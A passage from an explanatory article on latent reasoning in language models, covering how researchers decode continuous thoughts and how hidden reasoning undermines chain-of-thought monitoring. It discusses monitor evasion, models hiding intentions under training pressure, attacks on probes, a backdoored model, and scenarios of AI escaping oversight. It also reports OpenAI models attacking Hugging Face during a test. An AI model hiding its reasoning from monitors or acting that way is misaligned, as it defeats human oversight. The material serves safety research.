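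The same separation between continuous thoughts and token embeddings appeared when the loop ran in a Llama model without any fine-tuning, so Coconut's training can't be the cause. Llama 3 8B uses different matrices for input and output, so its hidden states needn't resemble token embeddings anyway. A better comparison would be with the final-layer hidden states that the model computes while writing ordinary text, which might be just as far from the embeddings.

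By contrast, an informal experiment on CODI with Llama-3.2-1B suggests that the model's continuous thoughts stay close to the hidden states of text. The experiment used a tuned lens, which adds a trained linear map for each layer before the output matrix. The map converts hidden states from lower layers, which may represent information differently, into a form that the output matrix can decode. Maps trained on ordinary text worked better on CODI's thoughts than maps trained on the thoughts themselves. However, the maps trained on thoughts may have done worse because they had too little data. Each map has about 4 million weights, while 500 problems, the number used for the text maps, would supply only 3,000 thoughts.

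The two results needn't conflict, because one compares thoughts with the vectors that enter the first layer and the other with vectors that leave later layers. The models also differ, since Llama-3.2-1B uses one matrix for both input and output. The training methods differ too, since only CODI matches hidden states to those of written reasoning. Applying both measures to Coconut and CODI on the same base model would show which of these differences matters.

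### Similarity to written reasoning

In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) directly compared continuous thoughts with the hidden states of written reasoning. They used Coconut and CODI to train models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. For each written step, they compared the hidden state at its end with the average of a few neighbouring thoughts that they judged to correspond to that step.

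The vectors for the continuous thoughts and the written steps formed separate groups, but a trained linear map moved the thoughts onto the steps. Mapping raised the average cosine similarity by 0.61, so it was at most 0.39 before, since cosine similarity can't exceed 1. These thoughts don't point in the same directions as the hidden states of text, though they may hold similar information in different coordinates.

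That conclusion needs stronger controls. The map has nearly 17 million weights for vectors of 4,096 numbers, but Chang and colleagues built their dataset from only 1,000 problems. A map that large could fit the training pairs closely even if thoughts and steps were unrelated, and the researchers don't describe a separate test set. It could also score well on new problems by turning every thought into something like the average written step. A better test would check whether a mapped thought is closer to its own problem's step than to steps from other problems.

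They also used centred kernel alignment, which measures whether problems that are close together in one set of vectors are also close together in the other. If the rows of *Z* are the thoughts and the rows of *C* are the matching written steps, both with their averages subtracted, the score is

‖*Z*ᵀ*C*‖² / (‖*Z*ᵀ*Z*‖ ‖*C*ᵀ*C*‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A score of 1 means that the two arrangements are identical apart from rotation and scale. Chang and colleagues report a high score, but they calculated it from only 64 steps and give no baseline. With so few vectors of such length, the score can be high by chance. For 64 pairs of unrelated random vectors with 4,096 numbers each, it would be about 0.98. Real hidden states vary in fewer directions, which reduces the problem, but without a score for shuffled pairs the result is hard to interpret.

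Even a real similarity between the thoughts and the written steps could come from the question. For John's grass, both depend on the same prices and heights, so a thought that only copied the question would still somewhat resemble the written steps. This kind of measure can show that two sets of vectors distinguish between the same problems, but not that a thought contains "12 ÷ 4 = 3" or that the model uses that calculation.

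Chang and colleagues' interventions suggest that the models made little use of what the thoughts contained. Removing all the thoughts changed 10.7% of the answers, and replacing them with another problem's thoughts changed only 2.5%. Replacing a written chain with another problem's chain changed 95.0%. Much of the thoughts' benefit may come from what they all have in common, since replacing them changed fewer answers than removing them.

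They also edited thoughts to make them more like the mapped written steps, which raised accuracy on three arithmetic test sets by 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points. The gains were small but appeared for every model and both training methods. However, edits based on different ideas, such as moving a thought towards the token embeddings, gave similar gains, so the improvement is weak evidence that the thoughts encode written steps in particular.

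### Paths from one thought to the next

Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, treat the six thoughts as points on a path and study how the path moves. They ran GPT-2 versions of Coconut and CODI on 8,792 school arithmetic problems. One of their measures compares the lengths of successive steps along the path:

λ = log(length of the next step / length of the previous step)

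In CODI, λ was negative throughout, meaning the steps kept getting shorter. In Coconut, it rose sharply at the third thought. Duraipandian and colleagues conclude that CODI settles into a stable region, while Coconut branches into several candidate reasoning paths before settling.

The measure separates the two methods, but it doesn't support this explanation. λ is presented as a substitute for the Lyapunov exponent, which measures how quickly two paths with nearly identical starting points move apart. But λ comes from a single path and only reflects changes in step length. In Coconut, the step from the second thought to the third is unusually short, so λ rises when the next step returns to a normal length. Steps of length 10, 4 and 10 would give −0.92 and then +0.92, whether or not the model was considering alternatives.

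Most of the variation between thoughts seems to depend on their position in the sequence. When Duraipandian and colleagues applied PCA, the main directions separated early thoughts from late ones in both models, and the average paths for right and wrong answers largely overlapped. *Latent Reasoning Sprint #4*, one of a series of informal posts on CODI with Llama-3.2-1B, reports that the main direction of variation seems to track the token that ends the reasoning. *Latent Reasoning Sprint #3* took the differences between thoughts at different positions and projected them onto the vocabulary, but found no clear pattern.

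This also affects another of Chang and colleagues' results. They trained a small network to assign each vector a number that falls at every step from the end of the question to the start of the answer. It succeeded on 99.0% of paths, and they interpret this as evidence of a steady descent towards the solution. But if position is easy to read from a thought, the network could have learned to recognise positions rather than progress towards the solution.

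Path length isn't yet a reliable sign of whether an answer is correct. Duraipandian and colleagues associate shorter paths with correct answers in CODI in their discussion, but report in their appendix that correct answers had slightly longer paths in both methods.

### Readers that learn to interpret thoughts

A more ambitious approach is to train a decoder, a language model that takes in a hidden state and writes text about it. A decoder could write "12 ÷ 4 = 3" where vocabulary projection would show only "3", and could express results that no single token can.

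SIM-CoT, a 2025 method, adds an auxiliary decoder during training. As Duraipandian and colleagues describe it, the decoder aligns each thought with the corresponding written step. This gives every thought its own target, which CODI's training doesn't do, and is meant to stop thoughts from becoming nearly identical as their number increases. In Duraipandian and colleagues' tests, SIM-CoT removed the sharp rise in Coconut's λ and made CODI's steps shrink more consistently. These results show that the extra training affects the thoughts, but not whether the model relies on the steps that the decoder writes.

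A trained decoder might do some of the reasoning itself. Suppose a thought contains the 12 and the 4 but not their quotient. A decoder that has seen thousands of worked solutions could still write "12 ÷ 4 = 3", even if the latent reasoner never did the division. A decoder that is better at arithmetic needs less information from the thought. Training the decoder and the reasoner together, as SIM-CoT does, doesn't remove the problem, because a thought could encode a step that the decoder reads but the model doesn't use to compute its answer.

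Tuned lenses have a milder version of this weakness, since they are trained to predict the model's eventual output. In *Latent Reasoning Sprint #2*, tuned lenses detected the final answer most often at the second and fourth thoughts, while a different measure of the final answer was strongest at the third and fifth. Where an answer seems to appear can therefore depend on the method used to read the thoughts.

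Two controls would help. The first is to train an equally capable decoder on hidden states from the end of the question, before latent mode begins. If this decoder writes the same steps just as accurately, it may be working them out from the question, or the model may have computed them before its first thought. Either way, the decoded text wouldn't be evidence that the model reasons in its latent thoughts.

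The second control is activation patching, which replaces one continuous thought with another to test whether the model uses the decoded step. If the original thought decodes to "12 ÷ 4 = 3" and its replacement decodes to "12 ÷ 2 = 6", the model's answer should change to match. If only the decoded text changes, the test gives no evidence that the model used the step.

Coconut fine-tuned on ProsQA would be a useful test of any decoder, because the model gives almost the same answers without its continuous thoughts. If a decoder produced a convincing chain of deductions from those thoughts, it would be describing steps that the answer doesn't depend on.

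### Learning without written solutions

Liang and Pan also tested whether readable thoughts depend on training with written solutions. On 31-step chains, they removed the part of CODI's loss that matches hidden states, and the late intermediate results remained readable. When they also removed the loss on written chains, so that the model learned only from final answers, those results could no longer be read. In this setting, learning to write out the steps seems to have made the thoughts readable. But the model trained only on answers may also have solved fewer problems, in which case there would have been less reasoning to find.

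Readable steps can also arise without written solutions. Liang and Pan trained an ordinary three-layer network, with no continuous thoughts, to give the answer immediately. On five-step problems, each intermediate result appeared at the position of the next input, so the network worked through the chain as it read the question. A five-layer network showed little or no trace of them. If these networks trained on chains of every length, as CODI did, they were indirectly trained on intermediate results, because the answer to a short chain is an intermediate result of a longer one.

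Looped models are another useful comparison because developers can train them on ordinary text without assigning a written step to each run through the layers. The evidence on one of them, Huginn-3.5B, is mixed. *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, a 30-hour BlueDot Impact project, found that vocabulary projection sometimes shows the model refining its answer from one run to the next. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite a study of the same kind of model that found evidence against both gradual refinement and a structure like written reasoning. Neither finding applies directly to continuous thoughts, because Huginn doesn't feed its last hidden state into a new position.

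A stronger test would need a model that learned continuous thoughts from answers or rewards alone and clearly depends on them. Coconut without its staged curriculum doesn't qualify, because its continuous thoughts didn't improve its performance on arithmetic. The models that Butt and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning don't qualify either, because they generally did best when writing ordinary words.

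## Why unreadable reasoning worries safety researchers

AI developers supervise their models using automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought and flag signs of trouble, so that someone can block or review an action before it does harm. A model that reasons in continuous thoughts produces no written reasoning for a monitor to read. How much that matters depends on why written reasoning is informative and on how well tools for reading hidden states can replace it.

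### Why hard tasks leave a written trace

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, set out the standard argument for monitoring written reasoning. The 41 authors include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, writing for themselves rather than for their employers. The argument has four steps:

1. The most severe harms, such as sabotaging a project without getting caught, probably require planning, which takes a long series of steps that build on one another.
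2. A transformer can complete only a limited number of such steps in one pass through its layers.
3. To continue, it has to write down intermediate results, because tokens are its only way to carry information from the upper layers back to the lower ones.
4. People can usually understand these tokens, because the model learned to use words from human text and still uses them in much the same way.

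If all four steps hold, an overseer who reads the chain will see at least part of any plan that is too long for a single pass. Korbak and colleagues call this the externalized reasoning property. They don't claim it guarantees safety. Some dangerous actions may need little reasoning, especially once people trust AI systems with high-stakes tasks. A model could also write down the innocent part of its reasoning and do the rest within its layers.

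*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* gives a second reason to expect useful text, which is that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Korbak adds in a talk that models often fail to keep information out of their chains of thought when told to. This tendency is less dependable than the need to reason in text, because training could remove it without making the model less capable.

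Written reasoning can also be unfaithful, meaning that it misrepresents how the model reached its answer. If a user says they think the answer is 1020, a model may adopt that answer and justify it without mentioning the remark. Korbak argues that losing written reasoning would still matter, because researchers find most unfaithfulness on tasks that the model could do without a chain of thought, where the text need not show how the model got its answer. On harder tasks, the text has to contain some of the working. However, *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports monitoring failures on tasks where the model did need its chain of thought. The paper hypothesizes that chains become monitorable once the need for them is great enough.

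### What changes when hidden states go back in

The third step of the argument doesn't hold for continuous thoughts. In Stella's problem, a Coconut model can feed "gorpus" back to its first layer in a vector, so it can continue reasoning past one pass without writing anything.

The fourth step is in doubt too. Pretraining on human text gives words their usual meanings inside the model, but nothing similar gives human meanings to the 768 numbers in one of GPT-2's continuous thoughts. Researchers may still be able to decode a thought, but they can no longer assume that a long plan must leave something readable.

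The count of successive operations that Brown-Cohen and colleagues made for Gemma 3 puts a number on this difference. They call it opaque serial depth, and it covers only the operations between one readable result and the next. An ordinary transformer's depth is that of a single pass, however much it writes, because each token counts as readable. Other designs add to this:

| Design | Longest unreadable computation |
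|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | One pass through the layers |
| Looped transformer | One run through the repeated layers, times the number of runs, plus any other layers |
| Continuous thoughts | One pass, times the number of passes |
| Memory that stores vectors between conversations | No fixed limit |

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for one pass through a standard transformer:

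depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

*L* is the number of layers, *d* is the width of the hidden state, *S* is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms appear because a network can add *n* numbers in pairs, which takes about log₂ *n* rounds. For GPT-2, with 12 layers, a width of 768 and up to 1,024 tokens, the depth is about 800. Coconut's seven passes raise it to about 5,600.

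That is less than the 6,206 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated for the ordinary 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, though the two groups count operations slightly differently. By this measure, Coconut, the best-known latent reasoner, has less room for hidden serial computation than a medium-sized model that reasons in words. The worry is therefore premature for Coconut as it exists today. Researchers can also partly decode its thoughts on school arithmetic.

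But the depth grows with every thought. In a hypothetical model with 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text length of 131,072 tokens, one pass has a depth of about 8,600, and a thousand continuous thoughts would raise it to about 8.6 million. According to Sheffield and colleagues, no open model that reasons in words exceeds a depth of 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. Developers mostly add depth to ordinary transformers by adding layers, but they could add it to a latent reasoner by letting the model think for longer. The decoding results might not hold for such a model, because they come from small models that learned short calculations from written solutions.

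Writing some words along the way doesn't restore the limit either. In a model that alternates between words and continuous thoughts, later thoughts can attend directly to earlier ones, so a chain of hidden results can bypass the words in between. Sheffield and colleagues likewise assign a high depth to models that produce text while repeatedly feeding back a hidden state.

Depth measures the most serial computation a system could hide, and the system may hide much less. Coconut has seven passes available on ProsQA, for example, but the fine-tuned models seem to find the answer in the first pass. Depth is therefore more useful for ruling out long hidden reasoning than for detecting it.

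### Deciding which results are readable

Any figure for depth depends on which intermediate results count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that continuous thoughts are not readable, but they mention that projecting them onto the vocabulary might make them so.

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) shows how much a model's depth depends on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma is a Google model that produces many tokens in parallel and revises them over several steps. If the intermediate versions count as readable, its depth is at most 23,571, about 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model. If they don't, the depth is multiplied roughly by the number of steps, which is usually 12 to 16 and at most 48.

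Sheffield and colleagues judge readability indirectly, by how the model learned to produce its output. An output counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, and if nobody has since added new kinds of output or trained the model to use the old ones as a code for something else. Continuous thoughts fail this test because they replace a fixed vocabulary with arbitrary vectors. Soft Thinking's averages of token embeddings also fail.

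Developers can apply this rule before training a model, so it can help them decide what to build. But the rule doesn't depend on how the text turns out. Written reasoning still counts as readable if it drifts into gibberish during ordinary reinforcement learning, while Soft Thinking counts as unreadable even though models that use it seem mostly to follow the single most likely word. Sheffield and colleagues therefore want developers to report depth alongside direct tests of monitorability.

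### What developers have said they will do

Some of this argument has become industry guidance. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published the brief *Chain of Thought Monitorability* in 2026. It recommends that developers, all else equal, prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long serial work until interpretability methods provide similar insight. It also recommends that, until then, they count the harm to monitoring as "a significant con" of latent reasoning.

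The Forum also wants developers to publish monitorability tests, avoid training chains of thought to look nice, and consider monitorability when choosing a design. For example, a developer might give up a small gain in capability that would make the model's reasoning much harder to read. But the Forum allows other considerations to override these recommendations. It sets no maximum depth and doesn't specify how to establish that interpretability has caught up.

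In September 2026, *The Information* reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, uses recurrent depth, meaning that it runs some of its layers repeatedly. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, as saying that this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" if true. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who thought that OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few "redlines".

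Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Korbak's co-authors, replied that OpenAI cares deeply about monitoring chains of thought. He said the depth of its current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Several OpenAI researchers added that the company had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning readable. OpenAI also said it was deploying Astra with additional monitoring of its written reasoning.

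Pachocki's statement covers present models but doesn't set a limit for future ones. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* collects the questions the statement left open. Greenblatt asked whether someone could easily raise the number of loops after training, and whether the design would make much deeper successors attractive. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute had asked experts in circuit complexity how useful a limit on depth is. So far, they agreed that the limit has to be very low to give much protection. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard, since other companies might go further than OpenAI.

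According to these reports, Astra doesn't feed its last hidden state into the next position, so it doesn't use continuous thoughts. The number of useful loops per token is probably limited, whereas a chain of continuous thoughts could be as long as the longest text the model can accept. Many of the critics worried less about Astra than about the precedent it would set.

According to Sheffield and colleagues, OpenAI reported in its documentation that Astra was substantially less monitorable than the company's earlier models. This strengthens the case that written reasoning is becoming a weaker safeguard anyway. Pachocki also expects it to become harder to monitor for reasons unrelated to architecture. But the result could also support the argument about depth. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra may be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous best models, and that this may have contributed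 to the decline. Public information isn't enough to determine the cause.

### The forecast in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo's group had predicted in April 2025 that developers would adopt hidden reasoning because it makes models more capable. In the group's scenario, *AI 2027*, a leading company gives its models "neuralese recurrence" in 2027, before AI systems start to escape human monitoring. Neuralese is an informal name for reasoning in vectors that people can't read.

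The usual reason for expecting this, given in *The Specter Of Neuralese* by one of the scenario's authors, is that feeding back the vector itself would preserve information that is lost when the model writes words.

Published results on continuous thoughts don't yet show a clear advantage in capability, since even the 14-billion-parameter hybrid model only matched written reasoning on mathematics. Companies may instead be drawn to unreadable reasoning because it could save money. Kahn reports that looped transformers have matched standard ones in some studies with 50 to 90% less computation. Kahn also points out that concealed reasoning makes it harder for competitors to train their own models on a company's outputs. Companies could adopt unreadable reasoning for either reason, even if it never made models much smarter.

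### Whether vectors could be easier to inspect

Some people expect latent reasoning to help with safety. They think reinforcement learning will eventually turn written chains into private jargon, so overseers will need interpretability tools anyway. A continuous thought might then be better to study than text, because it could hold a complete idea in one vector, whereas a written chain spreads the idea over many tokens that all influence one another. Training a model to phrase its answers nicely might also distort its reasoning less if the reasoning looked nothing like an answer.

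The patching experiments on CODI give this idea some support, because with so few vectors the researchers could test every one.

However, six vectors may not be simpler to interpret than sixty words, because each vector could combine several ideas that an analyst would have to separate first. In Coconut and CODI, the same weights also produce both the thoughts and the answer, so training the answer can still change the reasoning. A LessWrong user who made this case put the chance that its main point is false at about 80%, and was especially unsure whether packing several ideas into one vector would help.

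An overseer with full access to a model that reasons in words can read its text, probe the hidden states behind every token, and check one against the other. Latent reasoning would make oversight easier only if the hidden states of a latent-reasoning model were more informative on their own than an ordinary model's text and hidden states combined.

### Catching a model that uses a hint

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared monitors on written and latent reasoning. They used four versions of Llama-3.2-1B: one that answered immediately, one that wrote out its steps, one that used CODI, and one that used SIM-CoT with its auxiliary decoder. The models were trained on either school arithmetic from GSM8k-Aug or everyday-knowledge questions from ECQA, a version of CommonsenseQA with written explanations.

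The monitors had to detect whether a model relied on a hint. Ferreira and colleagues added a hint to each question, a remark in which the user suggested the correct answer. They counted a model as relying on the hint if it gave that answer with the hint and a different answer without it. The monitors saw only the run with the hint. If the hints had been wrong, comparing the model's answer with the hint would have been enough, because the models rarely arrived at the same wrong answer on their own.

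The original models didn't use the hints consistently. CODI's accuracy on arithmetic even fell from 55.5% to 30.7% when the question included the correct answer. Ferreira and colleagues therefore fine-tuned all the models to exploit hints, saving versions throughout the training to get models that relied on hints to different degrees. After fine-tuning, CODI scored 94.5% with a hint and still 54.4% without one.

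They tested four kinds of monitor:

- A simple baseline flagged every answer that matched the hint.
- Qwen3-14B, an ordinary language model, received instructions but no special training, and judged the written chain and answer.
- A language model fine-tuned on labelled examples judged the available text. For the latent models, this was either the answer alone or a text version of the thoughts, from vocabulary projection or from SIM-CoT's decoder.
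- A trained probe used the hidden states at the answer.

Each score is an AUROC, the probability that a monitor ranks a random case of hint reliance above a random case without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SVAMP and SIQA contain kinds of arithmetic and everyday-knowledge questions that the monitors hadn't trained on. Ferreira and colleagues list the scores on these two sets and the change from the original sets, GSM8k and ECQA. The GSM8k and ECQA scores below are calculated by subtracting that change, so they may be off by 0.01 because of rounding.

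| Model | Monitor | GSM8k | SVAMP | ECQA | SIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | Fine-tuned, answer | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Answers at once | Probe | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Written chain | Qwen3-14B, chain and answer | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Written chain | Fine-tuned, chain and answer | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Written chain | Probe | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
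| CODI | Fine-tuned, answer | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| CODI | Fine-tuned, projected thoughts | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| CODI | Probe | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | Fine-tuned, answer | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| SIM-CoT | Fine-tuned, projected thoughts | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT | Fine-tuned, decoder's text | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| SIM-CoT | Probe | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

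The baseline scored between 0.56 and 0.74. On GSM8k, the best monitors did about equally well whether the model reasoned in words or in vectors. Written chains helped there because they often revealed that the model had relied on the hint. When it had, its answer contradicted the last step of its own calculation 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise.

Written chains helped much less on ECQA, because a model can write a plausible justification for almost any everyday answer. The chosen option was missing from the reasoning in 26% of cases with hint reliance and 7% of cases without it. To check this explanation, Ferreira and colleagues paired each case of hint reliance with a chain from another question, which forced a mismatch. The text monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

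They conclude that the task and access to a model's internals matter more than whether it reasons in words. The results support this for hint reliance, but two features of the experiment limit what they imply for the broader worry.

First, monitors could do well without learning anything about the reasoning. A text monitor scored 0.87 on GSM8k for the model that answers immediately, with no intermediate reasoning to inspect. The monitor may have learned to recognise problems that the model couldn't solve without the hint, where a correct answer probably meant that the model had used it. An overseer looking for sabotage would not have this clue.

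Second, to use a hint, the model only has to copy a number from the question, which doesn't take a long chain of steps. Korbak and colleagues' argument is about plans that are too long for one pass, so a behaviour that fits within one pass can't test it. Testing it would need a latent model that carries out a long, harmful plan in its thoughts and can't do so without them.

Ferreira and colleagues mention other limits. They studied one small base model and one kind of hint, and they trained the models to rely on that hint. Earlier work had also found that latent models' performance on question answering barely depends on their latent thoughts. They also cite a more directly relevant experiment, in which probes detected misaligned reasoning in a Coconut-style model even when its output looked harmless. The researchers in that experiment had trained the bad behaviour into the model through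 a backdoor.

### Text that any reader can check

The table combines two kinds of access that differ greatly in practice. Anyone with the transcript can check written reasoning, and a second reader can look at the same sentence and dispute what it means. Qwen3-14B reached 0.88 on GSM8k using only the text and a set of instructions.

Outside investigators have already relied on readable reasoning. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could reconstruct what had happened. Outside investigators still depend on the developer for the transcripts. The Frontier Model Forum deliberately doesn't recommend publishing them, because public scrutiny might push developers to clean up the reasoning.

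To interpret continuous thoughts, an investigator needs the recorded vectors, at least part of the model's weights, and a tool that has proved reliable on cases with known answers, rather than just a transcript. Ferreira and colleagues could train their probes because they knew which answers had changed with the hint. But developers may have few confirmed examples of rare and serious misbehaviour to train probes on.

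A tool that works on one set of questions may also fail on another. The probe for SIM-CoT scored 0.78 on ECQA but only 0.53 on SIQA, close to guessing. On ECQA, the decoder produced nearly the same fragment, beginning with "People", for every thought. The monitor that used this text still scored 0.80, about the same as the one that saw only the answer, so the score is a poor measure of how well the decoder worked.

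Training pressure can undermine both kinds of access. If developers reward a model for satisfying a monitor, it can learn to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning, and Ferreira and colleagues cite similar attacks on probes. They suggest designing latent models to be easier to monitor, for example by combining written and latent reasoning or by training the model so that some of its latent thoughts reveal particular behaviours. An overseer would still need evidence that the remaining thoughts didn't contain the important reasoning.
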